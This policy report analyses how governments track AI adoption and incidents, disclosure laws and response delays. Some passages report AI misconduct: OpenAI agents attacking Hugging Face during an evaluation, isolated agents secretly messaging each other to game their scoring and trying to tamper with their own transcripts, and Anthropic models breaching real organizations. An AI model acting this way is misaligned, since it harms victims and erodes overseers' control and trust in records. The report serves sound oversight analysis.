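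The incident channel could get warnings across the Pacific faster, but only about incidents that a government has noticed and is willing to admit. Neither country would learn about the other's internal models through it. Exchanging testing methods could be more useful for that. If both countries ran the same tests on their unreleased models and shared the scores, they could estimate the real gap without handing over any model, though each would need some reason to believe the other's results.

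## How AI use and AI incidents are recorded

Governments and researchers rely mainly on surveys, company records and news reports to learn what people do with AI and how often it goes wrong, since test scores and satellite images don't show this. They know a fair amount about how businesses use AI and much less about how governments do. They usually hear of an incident only if someone decides to disclose it.

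### Why surveys of AI use disagree

The US Census Bureau asks businesses every two weeks whether they have recently used AI. The share that said yes was 17.3% in the survey covering early November 2025, 21.8% by late July 2026, and 24.6% by early October, according to Kent Applied's tabulation, *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*.

Other surveys give much higher figures. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares three from late 2025. In these surveys, about 18% of firms used AI, 41% of workers used generative AI in their jobs, and 78% of workers had an employer that used AI.

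All three can be true, because the 0.9% of US firms with 250 or more employees provide 56% of the jobs. For example, nine firms might have 10 employees each and one might have 910. If only the large firm uses AI, 10% of the firms use it, but 91% of the workers have an employer that does. If half of the large firm's staff use it themselves, about 46% of all the workers use it.

Census Bureau data suggest that firm size explains less than a quarter of the gap between 18% and 78%, though Allen thinks it explains a considerable share. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a working paper from the bureau, also found that 18% of firms used AI. Weighting each firm by its number of employees raised the figure to 32%. Much of the remaining gap probably depends on who answers and what they count as use. The 78% comes from senior executives, who may feel pressure to say that their firms use AI. Someone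 filling in the Census form may not count a colleague who tidies up emails with a chatbot.

Estimates of AI use also depend on which firms are counted. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) describes a Goldman Sachs survey of 2,473 business owners, all of whom had been through the bank's program for small businesses. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of businesses paid for an AI product or service in September 2026, about twice the Census rate. That figure apparently comes from data on customers of Ramp, a payments company, who may be quicker than other businesses to buy software.

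A firm that uses AI may use it very little. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that 69% of firms used AI, but the executives used it for an average of 1.5 hours a week. Nine in ten reported that it had not affected employment or productivity at their firms over the past three years. In the Goldman Sachs survey, 86% of the businesses used AI but only 15% had fully integrated it into their core operations.

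### Three versions of one question

The Census figures are the best guide to the trend among American businesses, but the bureau has changed its question twice since November 2025. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison 2026) gives the wording of each version. The early results in the table come from *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok 2026), and the later ones from Kent Applied.

| When the bureau asked it | What it asked about | First result | Latest result |
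|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 to November 2025 | AI "in producing goods or services" | 3.7% | About 10% |
| November 2025 to October 2026 | AI "in any of its business functions" | 17.3% | 24.6% |
| Since 19 October 2026 | "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that this used to be called AI | 24.2% | 25.0% |

Most of the apparent near-doubling in AI use between the first two rows in late 2025 came from the broader question. The 7.3-point rise in the second row is more trustworthy because the wording stayed the same for those 46 weeks.

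The third version follows an order by President Trump that federal agencies call AI "Super Intelligence". In the first survey with the new name, the share of firms answering "do not know" rose from 9.6% to 13.9%, according to IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI*. The share answering "no" fell by 3.9 points and the share answering "yes" by 0.4 points. Among firms that gave a definite answer, the share using AI rose from 27.2% to 28.1%. If the new name confused people, it seems to have confused mostly those who would otherwise have said no. Nobody has shown that the new name caused the change, and a different group of firms answers each survey.

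Short-term changes in these figures can mislead even when the question stays the same. The bureau sends each survey to about 200,000 businesses, and in late 2025 only about one in ten answered. In September 2025, a widely shared chart appeared to show AI use at large companies falling from about 14% to 12%. Under the broader question, the rate for companies with at least 250 employees rose from about 30% in early 2026 to about 40% in October. Because the wording changed, it is impossible to tell whether the earlier dip was real, but large companies were clearly not abandoning AI.

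AI use also varies widely by industry. In spring 2026, about 40% of firms in the information sector and 34% in finance and insurance used AI, compared with 14% in retail, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). A labor ministry that tracked only the national average could miss rapid change in one of these sectors.

### Company records, registers and the AI Agent Index

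AI companies can study how people use AI without surveys, from records of what their customers type. OpenAI's *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025) reported that 73% of consumer messages in June 2025 were unrelated to work, up from 53% a year earlier. A survey of firms would miss nearly all of this non-work use. But each company has records only of its own customers and chooses what to publish, and the developer of an open-weight model has no record of what people do with their own copies.

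Official registers are more consistent, but they usually record which products are permitted rather than how much they are used. The US Food and Drug Administration lists more than 1,000 medical devices that use AI, most of them for radiology. The list doesn't show how many hospitals have bought a device or how often it is wrong. China's register of generative AI services has the same limitation.

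The most detailed public record of AI agents is *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, by Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026). They looked for 45 pieces of information about each of 30 prominent agents available at the end of 2025, using public documents and correspondence with developers. They found nothing for 17% of the entries overall, but for 56% of those on safety. They found no information about outside testing for 23 of the 30 agents. When they asked the companies to check the entries, they received substantive comments on only four agents.

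The index also shows why it is hard to measure what agents do. Six of the 30 agents present themselves to websites as ordinary browsers, so an online shop can't easily tell how many of its visitors are agents. For 21 of the 30, Staufer and colleagues found no sign that the agent tells people by default that it is an AI.

Nearly all of these agents run on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. That makes them easier to track, because someone who has tested those models already knows something about most of the agents. But Staufer and colleagues left out agents that companies use only internally. That rule would have excluded the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, because OpenAI was running them in an evaluation.

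### Use that governments don't announce

US federal agencies must publish inventories of how they use AI, and they reported more than 3,000 uses for 2025. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies are exempt, and auditors have found other agencies' inventories incomplete or inaccurate. *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* (Atkinson and O'Bryan, 2026) tries to detect undeclared use by looking for AI-written text in government publications.

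Researchers collected 3,068 public documents from four American and six Chinese sources and ran them through Pangram, a commercial program that estimates how much of a text AI wrote. The program flagged almost nothing in documents from 2021, before ChatGPT was released. In documents from early 2026, it flagged an average of 7% of the text from the Chinese sources and 5% from the American ones. Four of the ten sources showed statistically significant signs of AI writing.

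The Cyberspace Administration of China, which writes many of the country's AI rules, scored 13%, one of the highest scores among the Chinese sources. The US Army's journal *Military Review* scored 10%, while documents from the White House science office showed no sign of AI writing. The White House office contributed only five documents in 2026, too few to show that AI has come closer to policymaking in China than in the United States. If one in ten of the office's documents contained AI text, a sample of five would still include none of them 59% of the time.

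The detector is another weakness. Independent tests rate Pangram highly, but few have checked how well it works in Chinese, and the company helped to fund the study. Even a correct result may only mean that a press officer used a chatbot to polish an announcement. Atkinson and O'Bryan suggest repeating the analysis every month to decide where to look more closely. That is a sensible use because the analysis is cheap and doesn't need a government's cooperation.

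AI use in diplomacy is almost invisible. Pozniak and Sania (2026) argue in *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap* that the most consequential uses in foreign policy are the hardest to see. Governments don't want their rivals to know which judgments they base on AI, and their suppliers have commercial reasons to say little. If an AI summary misrepresented another country's position during a crisis, officials would probably keep it secret too.

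Pozniak and Sania screened 79,954 publications, mostly by title and abstract, for research that evaluates AI for foreign policy. They found 12 papers, seven of which used substitutes such as the board game *Diplomacy*. Twelve papers in eight years is very few for a use of AI that could affect whether countries go to war, though the percentage means little because most of the publications were unlikely to be about foreign policy. Governments may have done classified evaluations, but those would inform only their own officials.

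### Does slow adoption leave time to adjust?

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor find slow adoption reassuring. They argue that AI methods advance faster than people turn them into products, and that organizations take even longer to change how they work to use them. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because owners had to rearrange the buildings and the work around them. If AI spreads in the same way, its largest effects will also take decades, and people can correct mistakes as they go.

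Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are most dangerous. One of their examples is a program that hospitals used to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In practice it missed two thirds of cases. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, and by then a prediction was of little use. After failures like this, hospitals and regulators have good reason to test the next product more carefully.

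The surveys of firms mostly support this argument. Three years after ChatGPT's release, fewer than one in five American businesses said they used AI. In the winter of 2025–26, the Census Bureau asked firms how AI had affected their total employment. As Tabarrok notes, 95.7% reported no change. The rest were split almost evenly between increases and cuts. Those answers are nearly a year old, and AI systems have improved a great deal since.

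Consumers have adopted AI much faster, partly because they can open a chatbot on a phone without redesigning a factory or getting a manager's approval. USAFacts' *How many Americans are using AI* (2026) reports that in June 2025, more than half of American adults said someone in their household had used AI in the previous two months. The Census Bureau did not publish those answers until April 2026, about ten months after collecting them.

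Narayanan and Kapoor answered figures like these by pointing out that many people who had tried AI used it rarely, so it accounted for only a small share of working hours. The survey of workers that Allen used found a similar pattern in November 2025, when 41% used generative AI for work but only 12% had used it every day of the previous week. This argument is strong for productivity and jobs, which depend on how much people use AI, but weaker for harms that can result from a single use, such as a chatbot giving dangerous advice to someone in distress.

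The argument is weakest for incidents that don't depend on adoption. No customer had to buy or install anything for OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face. Slow adoption, which gives hospitals and employers time to prepare, gives no extra time to a company attacked by another company's agents. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that ordinary security measures can prevent many such attacks. They may be right, but those measures have to be in place before a company runs the test.

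### How databases count incidents

The two best-known public lists of AI incidents work differently. The AI Incident Database, which went online in 2020, lets anyone submit a report, usually a news article, about an event in which an AI system allegedly caused or nearly caused harm. Human editors decide whether the event qualifies and whether it is already listed, then record details such as who developed the system, who used it and who was harmed.

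The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that records AI incidents mostly automatically. Its software scans news articles, groups those about the same event, and separates incidents, which led to harm, from hazards, which plausibly could have. The software can cover far more articles than a team of editors can read, but it can also count two accounts of one event as two events.

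Even careful editors have to decide what counts as one incident. About 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, but the attack was a single event. Anthropic disclosed in one announcement that its models had breached three organizations, which an editor could list as one incident or as three. Counting announcements, victims or agents would give very different totals for the same summer.

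Both lists also depend heavily on the press. The number of cases on a list is roughly

recorded cases = events × share that become public × share that the list picks up

A count of AI incidents can rise because AI is causing more harm, because journalists are paying more attention, or because the people who run the list have become better at finding cases. Stanford's *AI Index Report 2025* gave 233 incidents from the AI Incident Database for 2024, up 56% from 149 in 2023. If the true number of incidents had stayed the same, an increase in the share recorded from, say, 20% to 31% would have been enough to produce that rise.

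News outlets may report a kind of harm less often once it becomes familiar, so the number of recorded incidents could fall even as the number of victims grows. The first scam to use a cloned voice was news around the world, but the thousandth may not get an article even in a local paper.

Comparing incidents with use would help, because more use should lead to more incidents even if AI becomes no more dangerous. In the Census figures, the share of businesses using AI rose by 42%, from 17.3% to 24.6%, in less than a year. If incidents at businesses had also risen by 42%, the number per business using AI would have stayed about the same. For most kinds of AI, nobody has figures on both incidents and use that cover the same users. The latest edition of Stanford HAI's *AI Index report* lists the data needed to track AI's effects among the things that are lagging behind the technology.

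### Estimating the missing cases

The overlap between two incomplete lists can give a rough idea of how many cases neither contains. Biologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch some, mark them, put them back, and see how many of the next catch have marks.

Suppose one list has 200 incidents, another has 150, and 60 are on both. The first list then contains 60 of the second list's 150 cases, or 40%. If it also contains 40% of all incidents, its 200 cases imply a total of 500. In general,

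estimated total = (cases on the first list × cases on the second list) ÷ cases on both

Together the two lists contain 290 different incidents, because 60 of the 350 entries are duplicates. About 210 would therefore be missing from both.

The estimate assumes that being on one list makes a case no more likely to be on the other, which is a poor assumption for lists that draw on the same news. If both lists took their cases only from journalists, and journalists reported only half of all incidents, the estimate of 500 would cover only the reported incidents, and the true total would be 1,000. Even for reported incidents, the estimate would be too low if famous ones tended to be on both lists and obscure ones on neither.

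Other errors push the estimate up. If the two lists described 20 of the 60 shared cases so differently that no one matched them, the estimate would rise from 500 to 750. Lists that covered different languages would also share few cases, which would make the estimate too high. If one list included hazards, someone would have to remove them before comparing it with a list of actual harm.

A source that doesn't depend on journalists, such as insurance claims or confidential reports from companies, would make a much better second list. Two lists drawn from the news can still show that many publicized cases are missing, but they contain almost no information about incidents that never become public.

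### How long incidents stayed hidden

Several incidents from 2026 show how long news can take to become public. The Hugging Face dates come from OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) and Fortune's coverage of it. The Anthropic dates come from Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

| Incident | When it happened | Who learned of it, and when | Delay |
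|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face tells the public on 16 July; OpenAI finds on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible; detailed reports appear on 26 August | 5 days to the first disclosure, 9 to the likely culprit and 46 to the detailed reports, all counted from 11 July |
| An AI incident at Australia's Medicare portal | 18 June | The Australian government hears of it on 10 September | 84 days |
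| Anthropic's models breach three organizations | During tests dating back to April | Anthropic tells the public on 30 July | Up to three or four months |

The public learned of the Hugging Face attack quickly because the victim noticed it and disclosed it. Identifying the attacker took longer, and understanding the attack took longer still. METR found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had been exchanging messages, and concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the evaluation was scoring them. An incident entry written on 16 July could have recorded an attack on an AI company, but not that another company's AI had carried it out.

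Anthropic's breaches happened because the company had set up some of its cybersecurity tests incorrectly, which let its models reach real organizations. One model's actions affected 15 systems. In September, Reuters reported that Anthropic had disclosed a fourth hacking incident. When a developer is the first to discover such a breach, others learn of it only after the developer discloses it or a victim notices independently.

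The Medicare delay matters most for a government's ability to respond. The government learned of the incident 84 days after it happened, so a ministry that needed only a week to respond would still have finished on day 91. Hiring more people to read the news, or buying better software to sort it, would not have shortened the 84 days. A legal duty to report incidents could have, if the company responsible had itself noticed the incident.

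These three cases can't show how long incidents usually stay hidden, because nobody can measure the delay for an incident that is still secret. On 1 August, the Medicare incident was 44 days old and the Australian government had not heard of it. An average delay calculated that day from the cases in the news would have looked shorter because it left that incident out. Any average calculated today has the same fault, since an incident from this summer that takes a year to come out will not appear on a public list until the summer of 2027.

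## How governments learn of developments and how fast they respond

Governments can collect information about AI developments themselves, as well as hear about them from victims, journalists or companies. In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021), Jess Whittlestone, then a researcher at Cambridge, and Jack Clark, then at Anthropic, set out a detailed plan for doing so. They pointed out that officials used inflation figures to manage the economy and traffic counts to plan roads, but learned about AI mostly by calling experts together, which was slow and irregular.

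### A plan from 2021

One of their examples was face recognition. In 2018 a project called Gender Shades found that commercial systems from IBM, Microsoft and others performed inconsistently for people of different genders and skin types. A year later the US standards agency, NIST, tested more than a hundred systems and published 1,200 pages of analysis. Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to run such tests continuously, because companies keep updating their systems. They also suggested publishing rankings, so that companies would compete to do well.

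Much of what they proposed now exists in some form, though governments run only part of it.

| Proposal in 2021 | What exists in December 2026 | Who runs it |
|---|---|---|
| Test AI systems for harmful behavior | Evaluations of frontier models, some of them before release | Government institutes, including Britain's and America's |
| Record cases of harm | The AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor | A nonprofit and an international organization |
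| Measure adoption in each sector | A survey of businesses every two weeks | US Census Bureau |
| Track who holds the compute | Estimates from satellite images, permits and trade records | Mainly Epoch AI |
| Hold competitions to measure progress | The AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in 2025, for AI systems that find and repair software flaws | DARPA, the US military's research agency |

Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to set the aims and keep the core data even when outsiders did the work. They warned that a government might otherwise pay for a measurement body with no connection to the people making decisions. They recommended starting with small projects, each for an official who needed the answer. The specialists who read DeepSeek's V3 paper in December 2024 had useful information but no reliable way to get it to officials.

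In their plan, Whittlestone and Clark assumed that governments would examine only what an ordinary customer could see, and said they were not asking for privileged access to companies' internal work. That limit matters much more now than it did then. It would exclude every internal model, including those that METR studied at Anthropic. In a September 2026 paper, Chan, Clark and colleagues make a stronger proposal, asking policymakers to consider requiring companies to report on their internal AI research.

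Whittlestone and Clark also predicted that if governments ignored the plan, companies would increasingly know things that governments didn't, and surprised policymakers would write hurried, poorly informed laws. The first part has come true at least once, since METR found that Anthropic's public risk report in August understated how fast the company was accelerating. They also expected companies to fund measurement that served their own commercial interests. That prediction has been less accurate, because METR and Epoch AI now do much of the measuring and neither obviously serves the industry, though METR depends on companies for access.

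### The bodies that gather evidence

The British government founded its AI Security Institute in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. It tests frontier models for dangerous abilities, such as hacking or helping someone make a biological weapon. Companies often let the institute test models before release, which gives the government some warning and the company a chance to fix any problems the testers find. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, also tests models under voluntary agreements with developers. It has evaluated Chinese models too, including DeepSeek's, which it can download without permission.

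The European Union's AI Office is part of the European Commission, which since 2 August 2026 has had the power to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, test the models and impose fines. A panel of independent scientists can also send the office a formal alert about a model that seems to pose a risk across the EU, which gives specialists the route to officials that they lacked in DeepSeek's case. But most of the office's powers concern models that a company offers in the EU, so an institute that relies on companies' cooperation may see a new model before the office does.

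Two international groups assess published research instead of testing models. More than 100 experts contributed to the second edition of the International AI Safety Report, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), with Britain's institute as its secretariat. Outside specialists review early drafts. Senior scientists, companies, civil society groups and a panel of government nominees then comment on a combined draft, and the writers decide what to change. The report makes no policy recommendations, which probably makes it easier for countries that disagree about regulation to support it. The panel has nominees from 29 countries, including China but not the United States, where companies build most frontier models. American researchers and companies still took part.

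The UN General Assembly created the second group, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in 2025. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity to assess evidence and have no power to regulate, according to UNRIC's *AI explained*. The panel's *Preliminary Report*, published on 1 July 2026, warned that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. Many countries cannot evaluate the most advanced systems themselves, according to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026). The panel called the institutions that should provide independent assessments "embryonic", according to The Indian Express' *Why the UN’s first scientific report on AI wants governments to act*.

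Maria Ressa, who leads the UN panel with Yoshua Bengio, told The National that the panel included a finding only if there was broad scientific agreement on it. This makes its warnings harder to dismiss, but the newest evidence is the most likely to be missing because few scientists have had time to check it. The UN panel and the Safety Report reach similar conclusions, but Bengio also chairs the Safety Report and both rely on much of the same research, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than agreement between two unconnected groups would be.

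### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues use the term "evidence dilemma" for the problem that AI changes quickly while evidence about its risks arrives slowly. A government that acts early may adopt a useless or harmful rule that is hard to remove, but one that waits for proof may leave people exposed to serious harm. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) added that waiting could make some risks impossible to reduce, for instance after a sudden leap in capabilities.

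The Safety Report has a similar problem. The first edition, published in January 2025, already referred readers to a separate note on advances made after it was written. By October, according to Bengio and colleagues, the best scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from more than 100 fields, had risen from about 5% to 25%. On a test of exploiting known flaws in real software, models' first-attempt success rate rose from under 10% to almost 30% during the year. An official using the January edition in October would have known little about either change, so the writers published their first interim update that month.

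The UN panel also plans short briefs on urgent topics before its next annual report, which is due for a meeting in May 2027. Interim updates get findings to officials sooner, but they can't speed up the research itself. If a company takes a year to reorganize around AI and economists take another year to collect the data, officials will still wait at least two years to learn the effect on jobs.

Whether to act before the evidence arrives depends on how likely the harm is to come first. Suppose that a rule costs *C* and would prevent a harm of *H*, that the danger has a probability *P* of being real, and that officials will know for certain in a year. If the danger is real, there is a chance *Q* that the harm arrives before they know. Adopting the rule now costs *C*, while the average cost of waiting is

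*P* × (*Q* × *H* + (1 − *Q*) × *C*)

Suppose a rule costs $1 billion, the possible harm is $20 billion, and there is a one in five chance that the danger is real. If *Q* is 10%, waiting costs $580 million on average, so it is better than acting at once. If *Q* is 50%, waiting costs $2.1 billion on average, so acting at once is better. The average costs are equal when *Q* is about 21%.

Nobody can put numbers like these on most AI risks, and few rules would prevent all of a harm. But the example shows why two officials who agree about the danger can disagree about when to act if one expects more warning than the other. It also shows that the dilemma is mildest for rules that impose little burden and that officials can reverse. A duty to disclose test results is one such rule, and it produces some of the evidence officials would otherwise wait for.

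### What developers have to disclose

The EU AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act all require some developers to give information to a government. The first two are in force. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

| | EU AI Act | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine disclosure | Developers notify the Commission within two weeks of a model reaching the threshold for "systemic risk", and document their tests | Large developers publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model, and send the state summaries of risks from internal use, normally every three months | Large developers publish a safety framework |
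| Deadline for serious incidents | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days for a first report under a voluntary code | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
| Who hears of an incident | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | The state's Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, an authority such as the police | The state, which is setting up an office in its Department of Financial Services |

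In the EU, the threshold is normally 10²⁵ computing operations in training. California's law applies above 10²⁶, and its strictest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The voluntary code explains how developers can meet the EU's requirements. Its shortest reporting deadline is two days, for serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

These deadlines start when the developer learns of an incident, so they don't make the developer detect it any sooner. OpenAI realized on 20 July that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face nine days earlier. A 72-hour deadline would have expired on 23 July and a 15-day deadline on 4 August, but Hugging Face had already told the public of the attack on 16 July. The legally required report would mainly have helped the government learn who was responsible. Such a report would matter more for an attack that the victim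 never noticed.

An event also has to meet the law's definition of an incident. Under SB 53, losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or injury, and the Hugging Face attack caused neither. Another part of the definition covers a model that deceives its developer to evade the developer's controls in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Chan and colleagues note that the agents tried to tamper with their own transcripts. A lawyer could argue that this part therefore applied, or that it did not because the risk of catastrophe had not materially increased. A developer with two weeks to decide might reasonably choose either reading, so the state might not receive a report.

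The summaries of risks from internal use that developers send to California come closest to what an official would need to follow internal models. But SB 53 doesn't specify which measures a developer must include, such as the share of research that AI performs or the rate at which models are improving. Two companies could comply and still send summaries that the state couldn't compare. The public will learn even less, because the state keeps the incident reports confidential and from 2027 will publish only an anonymized annual summary.

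On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House accord. The Associated Press and Forbes reported that it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. The auditor is the most useful addition, since SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they used outside evaluators but doesn't make them hire any. The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. How much it helps governments will depend largely on whether the auditors report to anyone besides the companies that hire them.

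### How much changes during a delay

If a measure doubles every *d* months and a government takes *L* months to respond, the measure grows in the meantime by a factor of

2^(*L*/*d*)

The UN panel found that the complexity of tasks AI can do was doubling every four to seven months, according to The Straits Times' *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns*. The table applies the four-month and seven-month doubling rates to some real delays.

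| Delay | Example | Growth if the measure doubles every 7 months | Growth if it doubles every 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 days | California's usual deadline for reporting an incident | 1.05 times | 1.09 times |
| 3 months | From the signing of SB 53 to its taking effect | 1.3 times | 1.7 times |
| 12 months | Roughly, from the signing of the RAISE Act to its taking effect | 3.3 times | 8 times |
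| 24 months | From the EU AI Act's entry into force to the Commission's powers over general-purpose models | 11 times | 64 times |

Shortening the incident deadline from 15 days to three would therefore make almost no difference to how far AI has advanced by the time a government hears of an incident, though it could make a great difference to the victims of an ongoing attack. The months that legislators and regulators take to respond matter far more for keeping up with capabilities. By the same formula, if the doubling time falls from seven months to four, a government has to respond in 43% less time to face the same amount of change.

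An eightfold increase in a model's time horizon can raise the risk by much less than eight times. Suppose an attack takes a skilled person 20 hours, and that the curve METR fits to its results, with a slope of 0.6, also describes this kind of work. A model with a two-hour time horizon would succeed about 20% of the time, and one with a 16-hour horizon about 47% of the time, a little over twice as often. If the attacker can make ten independent attempts, the chance of at least one success rises only from 89% to nearly 100%, so most of the risk would have existed before the delay began.

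Risk also depends on things that no measure of models includes. Someone who wants to make a biological weapon needs materials and laboratory skill as well as advice, and Bengio and colleagues found it difficult to judge how much those barriers still hold people back. Software companies can use the same AI as attackers to find and repair flaws first. A safeguard might reduce the risk while capabilities rise, or someone might publish a way around a safeguard and sharply raise the risk without any new model. The delay arithmetic is best for estimating how out of date an official's picture of AI will be, since it doesn't measure how much harm to expect.

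### Agreeing on the response in advance

A government can save the most time by deciding on its response in advance. Suppose it needs one month to notice a development, two to measure it, one to inform ministers and 12 to pass a law. In those 16 months, a measure that doubles every four months grows 16-fold. If legislators have already approved the response and officials need only a month to put it into effect, the total falls to five months and the growth to 2.4-fold.

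Sarma and colleagues suggest triggers for reconsidering a policy, such as an AI system that can complete several-week software projects by itself, or AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. They would time each response according to the relevant evidence, so help for workers could wait for signs in the job market, while safety measures should respond to what models can do. Chan and colleagues also want governments to prepare, because in an intelligence explosion AI would progress faster than normal lawmaking. They suggest emergency plans and war games, which would waste little effort or money if the explosion never comes.

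Triggers work only if someone can measure them. METR's chart became unreliable above 16 hours, well short of several weeks, and the best-known figure for AI research automation comes from Anthropic, which produced it using its own models. Triggers can also go off by mistake. Simulations by Ho and colleagues indicated an acceleration in 38% of histories that had none. A government that halted development on such a signal would often do so needlessly. If the signal only required the company to admit independent evaluators, a false alarm would take up some staff time.

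Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, raises a more basic objection in *The Closing Window* (August 2026), which is that nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, or which test score means that a model can dangerously speed up AI research. Governments may learn where the threshold was only after a company has passed it. He is right that governments can't rely on a trigger to go off in time, but that is a reason to set it early and make the first response mild rather than to give up on triggers.

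### Making companies report more

Mandatory reporting would address a different part of the delay, since officials can't respond to an internal model they don't know about. Barnett recommends that developers report capabilities, incidents and stocks of chips, and that the law protect employees who speak out. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider having independent bodies evaluate AI systems before a company uses them internally. Both papers mention the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which keeps resident inspectors at nuclear plants, as a model for permanent supervision.

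Companies would object that a government could leak their methods. Governments could reduce that risk by collecting only results and having inspectors examine the methods on the company's premises. Companies could also object to the cost, though that objection is weaker for the largest developers than for small ones. Chan and colleagues think the strictest duties are most justified for companies whose AI systems are among the best at AI research or pass a set level of ability at it.

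They also worry that a government could abuse badly written powers to slow every company except one it favored. Splitting the work would help. For example, one body could receive reports, another could decide on restrictions, and a court could hear appeals, though each extra step takes time.

Governments also need staff who can evaluate the reports they receive. If a company sends California a summary of risks from internal use and nobody in the Office of Emergency Services can tell that an important figure is missing, the state is hardly better informed. Whittlestone and Clark expected that building measurement tools inside government would train such people, and this training may be as valuable as the data.

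### Limiting development early

Barnett goes furthest, because he wants governments to keep the option of stopping frontier development. He describes an international agreement that would ban training above a set amount of compute. Countries would move all but small groups of AI chips into monitored data centers, track the production of new chips, and restrict research that makes powerful models cheaper to train. He doesn't ask governments to impose this yet, but he recommends tracking chips, keeping their production in few places, developing ways to monitor their use, following AI capabilities, and starting talks between the United States and China.

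Barnett argues for starting soon because some changes are nearly impossible to reverse. Once researchers publish a more efficient training method, nobody can make others forget it. A company may delete a dangerous model, but it can't prove to a rival country that no copies remain. Other obstacles, such as governments' refusal to accept inspections, could disappear if leaders changed their minds. So his case is strongest for steps that prevent irreversible changes and weaker for steps that a government could take just as well in two years.

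Barnett cites the START treaties as evidence that inspections are possible, since the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive checks on their nuclear weapons despite deep distrust. But missiles are much easier to count than copies of a model, so he wants to control training, which needs thousands of chips, before anyone creates a model that would have to be contained.

Even the early steps have drawbacks. Barnett suggests that countries limit direct sales of AI chips to small buyers and encourage them to rent from large data centers. This would make the chips easier to track, but universities and smaller countries would depend more on a few cloud companies, mostly American. The UN panel already worries that power over AI is concentrating in this way. A full ban on large training runs would also delay medical and scientific benefits, and the delay would be needless if Barnett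 is wrong about the danger.

Rules based on compute can also go out of date quickly. Barnett cites estimates that imply a model needing 10²⁶ operations to train this year would need about 3 × 10²⁵ next year if efficiency improves threefold, which is below California's threshold. If efficiency improved 60-fold, the model would need less than 2 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the EU's threshold as well. The European Commission can adjust its threshold without a new act of parliament. In California, a state agency must review the law's definitions every year and recommend changes, but legislators have to vote on them.
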